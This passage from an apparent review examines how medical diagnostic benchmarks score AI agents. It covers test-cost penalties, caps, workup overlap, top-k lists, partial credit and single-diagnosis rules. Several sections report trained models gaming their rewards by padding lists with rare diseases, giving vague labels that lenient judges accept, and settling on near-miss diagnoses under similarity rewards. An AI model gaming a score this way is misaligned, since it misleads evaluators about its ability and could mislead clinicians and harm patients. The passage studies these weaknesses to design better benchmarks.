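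The weight on price seems very high. If the cost in the formula is in dollars, a deduction of 0.02 per dollar means a correct diagnosis is worth only $50. The fully trained agent would then lose an average of about 0.84 points for tests and their price, but earn only 0.53 for accuracy. If a benchmark used this utility as its final score, an agent that guessed immediately would beat the trained one. *CDPR* avoids this problem by reporting accuracy and cost separately in its results and by using the utility in training only to compare one step with another.

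Whether the trade-off looks good also depends on how much a correct diagnosis is worth. On a set of difficult cases from a private hospital, the *CDPR* agent was right 30.1% of the time at $17 per case, while DiagAgent-14B, an agent from another group, was right 34.2% of the time at $263. *CDPR* argues that the lower cost matters more in practice. By the rule above, that is true only if a correct diagnosis is worth less than about $5,900.

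### Capping turns, tests or money

A spending cap does not penalize testing until the agent reaches the limit. In the five-disease example, a cap of $2,400 per patient allows every test, so ordering everything is again among the best policies. A cap of $1,000 prevents that, but it also stops the agent from ordering the remaining tests for patients with a negative scan, the only patients who could benefit from them.

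A limit on average spending is more flexible than a limit per patient. With an average budget of $1,400 per patient, the agent can spend $400 on each patient with a positive scan and $2,400 on each of the others, and reach an accuracy of 0.75. If $1,400 is instead the most it can spend on any one patient, it can't afford the remaining tests for anyone, and its accuracy stays at 0.70.

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,428 real visits to general practitioners. The agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer the patient to a specialist. Its formal goal is to diagnose and treat as well as possible while keeping the average cost of tests and the average number of safety failures below set thresholds.

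Chen and colleagues object to deductions because an agent can offset a penalty for unsafe behaviour with points for accuracy. The objection is strong when the penalty stands for serious harm. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models they tested, 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Few people would want that accuracy to make up for the missed referrals. The objection is weaker when the deduction is for the price of tests, because doctors do have to decide how much to spend for a better chance of a diagnosis.

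The benchmark doesn't enforce the cost threshold when it evaluates existing models. It reports test spending and safety failures alongside accuracy, much as SDBench reports cost. The strict limit in the evaluation is ten turns per case, which the researchers set partly to stop models from asking questions endlessly. For training, they use a Lagrangian method, which converts a limit back into a deduction and adjusts the deduction's weight according to how far the agent exceeds the limit.

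Counting turns is an easy but poor way to measure testing. In the main experiments in *MedAction*, agents had eight turns but could order several tests in each. The rare-disease cases took an average of 6.81 turns with 1.92 tests per turn, or about 13 tests per case. The later reinforcement learning experiments limited the number of tests by allowing only one per turn. But a large genetic panel then uses one turn, just as a blood count does, so the agent has an incentive to choose the broadest test available.

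*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, which introduced DiagAgent, includes a milder cap in its reward. The agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns, whether it takes two or twelve. DiagAgent-14B averaged 6.66 turns, so in most cases the bonus probably gave it little reason to stop sooner.

### Comparing the workup with a reference

The fourth design scores an agent on how closely its tests match a reference list, usually the tests in the patient's record or the published case report. Several measures of overlap are common. Let A be the set of tests the agent ordered and M the set on the reference list.

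- Precision is the share of the agent's tests that are on the list, |A ∩ M| / |A|.
- Recall is the share of the list that the agent ordered, |A ∩ M| / |M|.
- The Jaccard score is the number of tests in both sets divided by the number in either, |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|.
- F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 2|A ∩ M| / (|A| + |M|).

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a more general score in 1977. For tests, it is shared / (shared + α × extra + β × missing), where each word stands for the number of tests of that kind. Setting α and β to 1 gives the Jaccard score, and setting both to 0.5 gives F1.

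Suppose the reference list has five tests. A targeted agent orders four tests, three of which are on the list. A shotgun agent orders fifty, including all five.

| Measure | Targeted agent | Shotgun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Tversky, α = 0.05, β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Recall alone rewards shotgun testing. Precision, Jaccard and F1 all penalise it, but precision can reward an agent for ordering a single safe test and stopping. A Tversky score can favour either the shotgun agent or the single-test agent, depending on how heavily it penalises extra tests.

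DiagAgent's reward is 1 point for a correct diagnosis, plus half the F1 score, plus the small bonus for finishing in time, with no account of test prices. The developers also trained versions without the F1 term. For the agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the term raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.44 and the average length of a case from 4.5 to 5.5 turns. The agent had learned to order more of the tests on the list, but its accuracy barely changed, from 60.4% to 61.5%. When *CDPR* compared DiagAgent with 15 other systems on its own cases, the two DiagAgent models had the most expensive workups, averaging $216 and $261, compared with $89 for the next most expensive system.

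*MedAction* combines overlap with its check on whether the agent's leading diagnosis moved further from the correct one. The agent states its leading diagnosis at every turn, and software measures the distance between the two diagnoses by counting the links between them in a medical knowledge graph, a network of related diseases. The reward is the number of documented tests that pass this check, divided by the number of tests in either set.

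If the targeted agent in the table moved further from the truth after one of its three documented tests, its reward would fall from 3/6 to 2/6. The developers cap the total test reward at 0.4 so it can't outweigh the full point for a correct diagnosis. They compared three versions of the training.

| Test reward | Accuracy on MedR-Bench | Accuracy on rare-disease cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
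| Jaccard overlap | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Overlap with the distance check | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding tests at all. The distance check adds 0.02 on MedR-Bench, an existing benchmark of clinical cases, and nothing on the rare diseases. Repeated runs of the final agent on MedR-Bench varied by about that much. These results, like the finding about generic panels, were not peer reviewed.

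The check did change the agent's behaviour. With the plain Jaccard reward, the agent's leading diagnosis moved away from the truth after 15.2% of its tests, and with the check this fell to 4.6%. It moved closer after about 35% of tests in both cases, so the share after which it did neither must have risen from about 50% to 60%. The agent may have become better at ignoring misleading results. It may also have learned to change its stated diagnosis less often, because an agent that never changes its diagnosis keeps full credit for every documented test. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

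Any overlap score depends on the quality of the reference list, which may include unnecessary tests and omit sensible ones. In *MedAction*, a sensible test that is missing from the case report earns no credit, uses up one of the eight turns and increases the denominator of the overlap score.

The DiagAgent team had a language model edit the real hospital records, keeping the tests most informative about the final diagnosis and removing routine ones. This shortens the list of tests, but it relies on hindsight. A test that ruled out a dangerous alternative may look unimportant once the final diagnosis is known.

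Repeated orders can also distort a count of tests. *MedAction* adds a small penalty for tests reordered under another name and uses a language model to recognise them. A price lookup like the one in SDBench should handle this more easily, since both names ought to lead to the same billing code and the agent would pay twice. *CDPR* groups blood tests that laboratories run together into panels and charges the agent for each panel only once per case. This prevents overcharging, but further orders from the same panel are then free, so only the separate deduction for each test discourages them.

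### Harm and unpriced orders

A test's price is a rough measure of what it does to a patient. In a sample case from *CDPR*, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis costs $29.73 and a blood-clotting test costs $18.00. Only the scan exposes the patient to radiation, yet the prices are fairly close. An agent that minimises cost would also prefer a cheap invasive test to a slightly more expensive one that carries no risk.

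Prices vary so much between benchmarks that a penalty designed for one may be useless in another. The *CDPR* agent spent an average of $37 per case on its main test set, while the final *MedAction* agent averaged $1,011 on a sample of rare-disease cases, although both benchmarks used prices from US Medicare fee schedules. Part of the gap reflects different patients and different tests. If a correct diagnosis were worth $10,000, the average *CDPR* workup would lose 0.004 points, the *MedAction* workup 0.10, and the basic o3 model's workup on SDBench 0.79.

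Some kinds of order have no price. *CDPR* charges nothing for physical examinations, which is reasonable for listening to the lungs but less so if an agent requests every examination for every patient. In the GPAgentBench-2K environment, the monetary cost covers only diagnostic tests, so treatments and referrals are free. Questions and examinations are also free, but they use up turns.

If the score deducted only the cost of tests, an agent could avoid that cost by referring everyone to a specialist. Chen and colleagues prevent this by counting an unnecessary referral as a separate failure. Kimi K2.6 referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have managed. It was not trained on this score, so nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid the cost of tests, but the figure shows how much an action can matter when a score doesn't penalize it.

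The United States Medical Licensing Examination accounts for harm more directly. Since 1999, its Step 3 has included computer-based case simulations in which candidates manage a patient over simulated time. They type their orders instead of choosing from a list, which avoids the prompting that affected the older paper simulations. Brian Clauser, Melissa Margolis and others at the National Board of Medical Examiners described the scoring. For each case, experts grade helpful actions by importance and inappropriate ones by how risky or intrusive they are. A statistical model then combines the number of actions in each category with their timing, using weights that reproduce experts' ratings of a sample of performances.

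Under this system, an unnecessary biopsy can lower a candidate's score more than an unnecessary blood test, regardless of their hospital prices. The system can also rate the same order as helpful for one patient and dangerous for another, which a price list can't do. But each case requires a lot of expert work. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* reports that physicians wrote about 3,300 weighted criteria for 399 cases in the DiagAgent project. That is about eight per case, enough to check the most important steps but far too few to classify every order an agent might place.

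## How long or vague lists of diagnoses earn credit

Many benchmarks let an agent submit a list of diagnoses and count the case as correct if the reference diagnosis is among the first few entries. In the five-disease example, an agent that orders no tests and names only disease A is right half the time. If it may list five, it can name all of them and be right every time without knowing any more about the patient. Vague entries can also raise its score, because a judge may accept "lymphoma" for any of several dozen diseases.

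### Why an extra entry never hurts

For case i, let yᵢ be the reference diagnosis and Lᵢ(k) the first k entries on the agent's list, or the whole list if it is shorter. Over N cases,

top-k accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Lᵢ(k)]

where the bracket equals 1 if the reference is among those entries and 0 if it isn't.

If a list has fewer than k entries, an agent can add one at the end without lowering its score. The existing entries stay on the list, so a correct case remains correct, and a wrong case becomes correct if the new entry matches. Adding an entry can lower the score only when the list already has k entries and one of them has to be removed.

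Exactly one of the five diseases is the reference diagnosis, so the chance of a match is the sum of the probabilities of the diseases listed. Adding even an unlikely disease raises that chance, so the agent does best by filling every place on the list with the most probable diseases. The table shows the result with no tests and after the $400 scan, which is positive only in patients with disease A.

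| Entries allowed | Chance of a match, no tests | Chance of a match after the scan | Gain from the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The scan adds less to the agent's score as the permitted list gets longer. With five entries it adds nothing, because the agent can already list every possibility. If the benchmark also charges for tests and values a correct diagnosis at $10,000, ordering the scan lowers the agent's score by 0.04 points, so an agent allowed five entries scores best by ordering no tests and listing everything. A benchmark that charges for tests to stop shotgun testing, but still accepts long lists, can therefore reward agents that don't investigate at all.

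Longer lists also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge accepts 2% of incorrect entries, and its errors are independent, a list of ten incorrect diagnoses has about an 18% chance of being marked correct.

### How much a longer list adds

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, a Google study by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), gives an idea of the size of the effect. It tested a medical version of the language model PaLM 2 on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model received each patient's history in one passage and could not order tests. Twenty physicians worked on the same cases, first unaided and then with either a search engine or the model.

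| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Average entries per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 10 requested |
| Physicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% | 6.4 |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 6.9 |
| Physicians with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% | 7.6 |

The model's score doubles between the first column and the second, although its lists are the same. Only the scoring rule has changed.

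The model was told to list ten diagnoses and cover many different possibilities, while the physicians could list between three and ten. The top-10 column therefore compares about ten guesses from the model with six or seven from a physician.

The model's longer lists can explain at most part of its lead. It was ahead at top-1, where list length makes no difference, and McDuff and colleagues report that it stayed ahead at every k up to ten. Each physician had to give at least three diagnoses, so unequal length can't account for the lead at top-3 either. Some of the 25-point gap at top-10 may come from the extra entries, but we can't tell how much from the published averages.

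List length matters more when comparing the model with search. Physicians who used the model scored almost the same as those who used search at top-1, but more than seven points higher at top-10. Nearly all of the model's advantage therefore came from diagnoses below the first, and the physicians who used it also wrote longer lists. The model may have suggested good candidates that search would have missed, or it may simply have suggested more candidates. Cutting every list to the same length before scoring would help separate these explanations.

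A lenient judge probably contributed little to the model's score of 59.1%. McDuff and colleagues counted a list as correct when a language model accepted any of its entries, but specialists who read the lists judged that 54% of them included the correct diagnosis.

The model gave ten diagnoses because the prompt asked for ten, so nothing here suggests that it was gaming the score. The study shows how much credit a list can earn under this rule, and why a top-10 figure should be reported with the length of the lists.

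### Four ways to hedge

An agent can lengthen its list in response to the patient, or it can add the same few diseases to every list. It can also hedge within a single entry by naming a broad category or joining several diagnoses. The table assumes that diseases A, B and C are all types of lymphoma.

| Form of hedging | What the agent submits | Does a limit on entries prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| More entries | A, B, C, D, E | Yes, beyond the limit |
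| Rare diseases added to every case | A, then the same rare diseases for each patient | Only if better candidates fill the list |
| A broad category | "Lymphoma" | No |
| Several diagnoses in one entry | "A, B or C" | No |

An agent can raise its score by adding the same diseases to every list if those diseases are common enough among the cases. Benchmarks built from published case reports include many rare diseases, because journals prefer to publish unusual cases. An agent with a spare place on its list loses nothing by naming one of them, even if the patient shows no sign of it. As an extreme example, every patient in the set that Hager and colleagues used has one of four abdominal conditions, so under top-4 scoring an agent could be right every time by submitting those four names without reading the case.

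Whether a broad category or several diagnoses joined into one entry earns credit depends on the judge. In the table, "lymphoma" and "A, B or C" each cover a probability of 0.85 with a single entry. A strict judge would reject both, but a judge that checks only whether the answer is consistent with the reference might accept them. Limiting the agent to one entry doesn't help if the judge is lenient, because the agent can put the whole list into that entry.

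### What models learn when a match earns reward

Hua and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 959 pathology cases. The model read the patient's history and a microscopic description of the tissue, then listed up to ten possible diagnoses and further tests to order. A larger language model judged whether the diagnoses included the reference diagnosis.

Hua and colleagues report that models exploited this reward by adding rare diseases to every case and by giving vague descriptions that fitted many diseases, which the judge favoured. Some of the listed diagnoses were impossible, such as a disease that doesn't occur in the patient's sex. Hua and colleagues blame the added diseases on unusual cases in the training data, and the success of vague labels on ambiguity in the judging. They don't report how often either behaviour occurred or how much reward it earned.

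A model trained with a reward of 1 for a match anywhere on its list and 0 otherwise gave an average of 9.56 diagnoses, almost the maximum. A model trained with a reward that shrinks as the list grows gave an average of 7.39. The extra diagnoses brought no visible benefit. The longer lists contained the reference diagnosis in 62.4% of cases and the shorter lists in 64.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

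This is what the top-k arithmetic predicts, but it doesn't prove that training made the lists longer. Hua and colleagues don't report the average length before training, so the model may have written long lists from the start. The prompt allowed ten diagnoses, though it also told the model to leave out unlikely ones.

Even the model trained with the better reward sometimes padded its lists. In one published transcript, a 96-year-old woman has a growth on her eyelid, and the reference diagnosis is Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. The model listed fibroma, angiofibroma and eight entries that began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor", "metastatic epithelial tumor" and "metastatic lipoma". A lipoma is a benign growth of fat, so "metastatic lipoma" hardly makes sense. In another transcript, the model gave nine entries but far fewer distinct ideas, because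 it named four diseases and then listed each of them again as metastatic. Two transcripts are too few to show how common this padding is.

The choice of judge also had a large effect. In the main evaluation, three language models judged each diagnostic model's lists and were told to accept the true diagnosis "or a close approximation". On the English cases, DiagAgent-14B scored 65.5% with one judge, 53.6% with another and 44.5% with the third, while Qwen2.5-72B's scores varied by no more than two points across judges. Vague entries that one judge accepts and another rejects would produce this kind of disagreement, though these figures alone aren't enough to confirm that explanation.

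*MedAction* reports a related problem with rewarding diagnoses that resemble the right one. Its developers measured resemblance by embedding similarity, in which software turns each phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with related meanings get similar lists. They hoped partial credit would give the agent more feedback than a plain right or wrong. Instead, the agent quickly settled on wrong diagnoses in the correct organ system. The same kind of reward for tests had led it to order tests that only resembled the right ones.

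The developers write that similarity rewards "consistently" led to hacking, but their account was not peer reviewed and includes no rates, transcripts or accuracy figures for these runs.

Partial credit for naming a related disease reduces an agent's incentive to test. In the five-disease example, suppose A to D are lung diseases and E is a heart disease. A correct diagnosis earns 1 point, the wrong lung disease earns 0.8 and confusing lung with heart earns 0.2. An agent that names A without any tests expects 0.87 points, and after the scan it expects 0.91. The scan adds only 0.04 points, down from 0.20 when only the exact disease counted, because the agent already gets most of the credit for naming a disease of the right organ.

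### Partial credit for near misses

There are still good reasons to give partial credit. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *H-DDx* that top-k accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. If a patient has influenza, a doctor who suspects another viral respiratory infection is close, while one who suspects migraine has misunderstood the case, but both score zero.

The method uses ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which is organized as a tree. Broad chapters, such as diseases of the respiratory system, divide into sections, then into individual diseases and subtypes. The agent lists five diagnoses, and software assigns each one an ICD-10 code and adds every broader code above it in the tree. The software does the same for the reference, which in this benchmark is a list of several plausible diagnoses for the patient.

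For a single case, their score, HDF1, is the F1 score from the earlier comparison of workups, applied to disease codes instead of tests. With C for the expanded set of reference codes and Ĉ for the expanded set of the agent's codes,

HDF1 = 2|C ∩ Ĉ| / (|C| + |Ĉ|)

Over a whole benchmark, Lim and colleagues average precision and recall across the cases before combining them.

Unlike top-k accuracy, HDF1 can fall when the agent adds an entry, because an unrelated disease adds codes that the reference doesn't contain. But broad labels still score well. One published case is a 48-year-old woman with bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways). Her reference list also includes bronchitis, tuberculosis, a lung tumour and fluid in the lungs, and expands to 13 codes. The table compares an invented list of three chapter headings with two lists that Lim and colleagues published. The code counts come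 from the ICD-10 tree and yield both published scores.

| List | Codes in the list | Codes shared with the reference | HDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's list, which includes bronchiectasis | 16 | 3 | 0.21 |
| "Respiratory disease, cancer, infection" | 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| MediPhi's list, which omits bronchiectasis | 15 | 8 | 0.57 |

The invented list would not help anyone treat this patient, but it scores higher than GPT-4o's list, which names her disease. All three codes in the invented list are correct, so its precision is perfect. GPT-4o's list also matches three reference codes, but its 13 other codes lower its precision.

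The calculation assumes that the software would assign chapter codes to such vague entries. This seems possible because its index includes chapters and sections, and it assigned MediPhi's entry "tuberculosis" to a whole section. A benchmark could stop vague entries from earning credit by rejecting any entry broader than an individual disease.

That would not remove the incentive to name something from every likely chapter. Under the formula, a new entry raises the score for a case whenever the share of its new codes that are correct is more than half the current score. The best overall score in the benchmark was 0.37, so in a case with that score, an entry helps if about a fifth of the codes it adds are correct. GPT-4o's list for a woman with a long history of lung disease includes pulmonary haemorrhage, which earned nothing. Replacing it with breast cancer would not improve the differential,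 but it would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.30 because breast cancer is in the same chapter as the lung tumour on the reference list.

These weaknesses matter for the study's main result. Lim and colleagues tested 22 models on 730 synthetic patients. MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy but second by HDF1. Lim and colleagues conclude that top-5 accuracy undervalued MediPhi's grasp of the general clinical picture. Its list for the woman with bronchiectasis supports this view, since four of the five entries are on or close to the reference list. However, a model could also gain from the switch to HDF1 by giving less specific answers. Comparing how specific each model's entries were would help decide between these explanations.

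Another of their cases shows that a strict judge can be wrong too. A 62-year-old woman with osteoporosis had severe chest pain after intense coughing, and the reference was "spontaneous rib fracture". MedGemma, a medical model from Google, listed "rib fracture", and the judge for top-5 accuracy gave it no credit. HDF1 treated the two diagnoses as closely related because they are close neighbours in ICD-10. Rejecting every inexact match avoids rewarding vagueness, but it also marks down answers most doctors would accept.

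### Limiting the list and matching fixed concepts

Another approach is to limit the number of diagnoses and translate each into a standard medical concept before comparing it with the reference. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) does this with the 302 journal cases that McDuff and colleagues used. The model may give up to seven diagnoses per attempt. It looks up each one in the Unified Medical Language System, a large catalogue of medical terms in which synonyms share a code, and submits the codes without seeing the reference codes.

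A program then checks the submitted codes against those of a differential written by human experts. No language model decides whether two diagnoses are similar enough, so vague wording is less likely to earn credit. "Lymphoma" has a different code from any particular lymphoma and earns credit only if the experts listed the general term. An entry such as "A, B or C" has to be split into separate codes, each of which counts towards the limit of seven. However, a reasonable answer can fail if the model picks a neighbouring code.

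Mapping entries to concepts doesn't remove the advantage of a long list. The main score is recall, the share of the experts' diagnoses that the model finds over five attempts. With seven entries per attempt, the model can submit up to 35 different diagnoses, and adding one never lowers recall. Le Bronnec and Yokota also report precision, the share of submitted diagnoses that are on the experts' list, which would be low for a model that reached high recall by guessing widely.

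The number of attempts also affects which system ranks first. Le Bronnec and Yokota compared four models under different settings, and the model that led the diagnosis task after one attempt no longer led after five. Both rankings are valid, because finding many plausible diagnoses is a different skill from finding a few accurate ones. But choosing to report only one of them determines how much a benchmark rewards breadth.

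A limit on list length makes comparisons fairer if every agent fills the list, because each then has the same number of guesses. But an agent that stops after two well-supported diagnoses is still at a disadvantage against one that adds five weak ones.

### The clinical case for breadth

Doctors write differentials because they don't yet know the diagnosis. Lim and colleagues note that a good list guides the choice of tests, helps doctors detect serious conditions with subtle signs, and counteracts the tendency to settle on one explanation too early. Models also have this tendency, as the cases of premature closure on VivaBench showed, and a scoring rule that punishes every additional entry could make it worse.

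In the case of the woman with chest pain, the correct diagnosis is a rib fracture, but the reference list also includes a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), either of which could kill her within hours. A doctor who wrote down only "rib fracture" would be correct but might still have taken an unacceptable risk.

McDuff and colleagues also favored breadth, for similar reasons. The specialists who judged the lists had read the full report and knew the answer, but they still had to write their own list of at least five diagnoses first. They then rated how comprehensive the other lists were, and judged that 55% of the model's lists contained every reasonable candidate. One physician who had used the model said it raised diagnoses that "would be important to think about" even if they proved wrong.

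Top-k accuracy doesn't reward this kind of breadth very well. Suppose again that disease E in the example is quickly fatal but treatable, while B is mild and gets better on its own. If the list has room for only two diagnoses, many doctors would write A and E. That list has a 0.55 chance of containing the reference diagnosis, compared with 0.70 for A and B, so top-2 accuracy favours listing the mild disease.

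A broad differential also creates work outside the benchmark, because someone has to rule out the diagnoses on it. Hua and colleagues suggest that models request redundant tests partly because they try to check every diagnosis on a broad list. A hedged differential can therefore lead to shotgun testing, even when the agent gives a reason for each test.

The right length for a list depends on what the agent knows when it writes it. In the example, listing all five diseases is reasonable after the history, when each is still possible. After a positive scan, only A remains, and the other four entries would be padding. So you can't tell from length alone whether a list is a careful differential or a hedge.

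Researchers can instead check how the list responds to evidence. An agent that is reasoning about the patient should drop diagnoses when a result rules them out, and its lists should differ between patients with different symptoms. If the same rare diseases appear on the list for a child with a rash and an adult with chest pain, the agent is probably adding them for the score. Researchers can also remove an important finding from the case and ask for a new list. If the list stays the same, it probably wasn't based on that finding.

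## Requiring one diagnosis or docking points for longer lists

A benchmark can discourage padded lists by accepting only one diagnosis, or by giving a correct diagnosis less credit when the list is longer. Both rules still depend on how the judge treats vague answers and answers that combine several diagnoses.

### One committed diagnosis

SDBench accepts one final diagnosis, and submitting it ends the case. Ending the case is essential because otherwise the agent could submit A, learn that it was wrong, try B, and work through all five diseases as if it had submitted a list.

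The answer is free text, so an agent could also write "A, B or C". Physicians wrote a five-point scoring guide for the judge that covers most such answers.

| Score | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The reference diagnosis or a more specific version of it, with nothing unrelated or incorrect added | Correct |
| 4 | The right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | Correct |
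| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or the right disease together with an unrelated one | Incorrect |
| 2 | A superficial resemblance, such as a different disease in the same category | Incorrect |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Incorrect |

Nori and colleagues set the pass mark at four because an answer with that score would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. An agent that names both the right disease and an unrelated one scores three and fails. If A and E are unrelated, answering "A" has a 0.50 chance of passing, while "A or E" has none. "Lymphoma" should also fail when the reference diagnosis is a specific lymphoma that needs its own treatment.

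The guide is less clear about two related diseases. Suppose A and B are both lymphomas and the agent answers "A or B". The answer can't score five, because half of it is wrong. The description of a three doesn't quite fit either, because B is related to A. The judge has to decide whether the error is major.

An agent can still consider many diseases before it commits to one. MAI-DxO, for example, updates a ranked list of three diagnoses after each new finding. The rule only prevents the agent from earning credit for the diagnoses it didn't choose.

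### Checking the judge

The SDBench judge is the language model o3. To check its grading, physicians at Microsoft independently graded 112 answers to the 56 held-out cases, half from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from the human participants. Nori and colleagues then compared the physicians' pass-or-fail marks with o3's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the human participants' answers.

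The lower kappa is less concerning than it looks, because the judge and the physicians disagreed on only five answers in total. When most answers get the same mark, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot. If two graders each pass 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them by chance, and three disagreements among 56 answers would lower kappa to 0.70.

In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. Such errors lower an honest agent's score slightly, but they don't reward hedging.

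The check is weaker evidence of how the judge would treat an agent trying to exploit it. In the benchmark, MAI-DxO and the physicians were both asked for one diagnosis, so the 112 answers probably included few deliberate hedges. Researchers could test this directly by adding a wrong disease to correct answers, or replacing the correct disease with a broader category, and counting how many answers the judge still accepts.

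### A reward that shrinks as the list grows

Hua and colleagues wanted their model to write a list but keep it short and well ordered. They gave each position on the list a weight, and rewarded the model with the weight of the position that held the reference diagnosis. For position i on a list of n diagnoses,

weight(i) = e^(−i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−j/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions from 1 to n. The constant τ (tau) controls how quickly the weights fall. If the reference diagnosis isn't on the list, the reward is zero.

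A list with a single entry has a weight of 1. For a list of three, the weights are:

| Position of the reference diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.15 |

So a model that puts the right disease first and then adds two more loses 0.27 points at τ = 0.8, or 0.44 points at τ = 1.5.

Hua and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for cases with only the initial information, to encourage the model to explore broadly. They set it to 1.5 for cases that also had test results, to make the model more decisive.

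The lower value reduces the penalty for extra entries but never turns it into a gain. Hua and colleagues prove that a shorter list scores higher than a longer one if both have the correct diagnosis in the same position. They don't analyse what happens when the model is unsure and an extra entry might turn a miss into a match.

That case is easy to work out from the formula. Let pᵢ be the probability that the disease in position i is the reference diagnosis, and wᵢ the weight of that position. The weights on any list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the probabilities, and an average can't be larger than its largest member:

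Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ ≤ max pᵢ

The right-hand side is the expected reward for naming only the most probable disease. A longer list can match this only if every disease on it is equally probable. The table gives the expected reward in the five-disease example before any tests.

| Diseases listed | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| All five | 0.41 | 0.33 |

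A model that maximised this reward would therefore name one disease every time instead of exploring broadly, even when it knew very little about the patient.

The model also gets 0.1 points for requesting tests that could distinguish between the diseases on its list, which might restore some of the incentive to list more than one. The judge's instructions don't cover lists of one disease, where there is nothing to distinguish. If the judge withholds the bonus from such lists, then at τ = 0.8 listing A and B scores 0.53 points on average, and listing A alone scores 0.50. At τ = 1.5 the two options score almost exactly the same.

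### What the trained models did

Hua and colleagues trained four versions of the model with different diagnostic rewards. The second column below shows the average length of the first list, the third shows how often that list contained the reference diagnosis, and the last shows how often the model's single diagnosis after further tests was correct.

| Reward | Entries | Reference on the list | Final diagnosis correct |
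|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match anywhere | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

All three shrinking rewards produced shorter lists than the plain one, and the steeper length penalty produced shorter lists than the milder one, as the formula predicts. But no version came close to listing a single disease, so a model may not learn the policy that earns the most reward. The prompt asked for a list of possible diagnoses, and the training may have been too brief to overcome that instruction.

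Changing τ partway through gave the best final diagnoses, by about six percentage points. Hua and colleagues report only one result for each version, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain would remain if the training were repeated.

Requiring one answer also changed how the model compared with larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's first lists contained the reference diagnosis 64.8% of the time, against 63.6% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than four times its size. But when each model had to give one diagnosis after seeing more test results, QwQ-32B was right 48.2% of the time and the smaller model 38.2%. A human expert who graded 50 of the cases found the same reversal.

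Hua and colleagues think the smaller model struggled to use negative results to rule out diseases, which requires both careful logic and medical knowledge. Evaluating only the lists would not have revealed this weakness.

### Stopping vague and impossible entries

Penalising long lists makes vague wording more tempting. If A, B and C are all lymphomas, as before, a lenient judge would count "lymphoma" as a single diagnosis, giving it an expected reward of 0.85, compared with 0.50 for answering A alone.

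Hua and colleagues changed the judge's instructions in two ways to stop models from earning reward with vague labels and impossible diseases.

The first change, conflict detection, checks for diagnoses that contradict the facts. The example in the judge's instructions is a list that includes testicular cancer for a patient with ovarian cancer. The instructions also require the judge to reject diseases that don't exist.

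The second uses the differential from the original case report. Most of the diseases on it are wrong but closely related to the right one, so a specific answer should match only one or two of them. The judge treats an entry that fits most of them as too vague. If the reference list is A to E, "lymphoma" fits three of the five and would fail.

An entry that fails either check loses the model 0.3 points and cancels the credit for any match. A list of three with the right disease first would earn 0.73 points at τ = 0.8, but an impossible entry further down would change the score to −0.3. This penalty strongly discourages adding diseases without considering them.

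The vagueness check relies on the judge comparing entries with the case's differential, but only 384 of the 959 training cases came with one. The check also works poorly when the differential is varied. If the differential contains one lymphoma, one carcinoma and one infection, "lymphoma" matches only a third of it and passes.

Hua and colleagues didn't train a version without these checks, so their results don't show how much either one helped. The finished model still gave "metastatic tumor" as a possible diagnosis for the woman with the growth on her eyelid. The checks also need a capable judge. When the team replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, the smaller model miscounted entries badly and made incorrect judgements.

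### What a single answer leaves out

Requiring one diagnosis removes the benefit of a long list, but it also removes information that a doctor would want. An agent that names diagnosis A with 51% confidence gets the same score as one that names it with 99% confidence. A doctor might start a risky treatment at 99%, but would probably want another test at 51%.

The rule also encourages guessing. A wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis both score zero, so an agent should always name something, even when the evidence doesn't favor any diagnosis. A benchmark can reduce this incentive by deducting points for errors or giving some credit for declining to answer.

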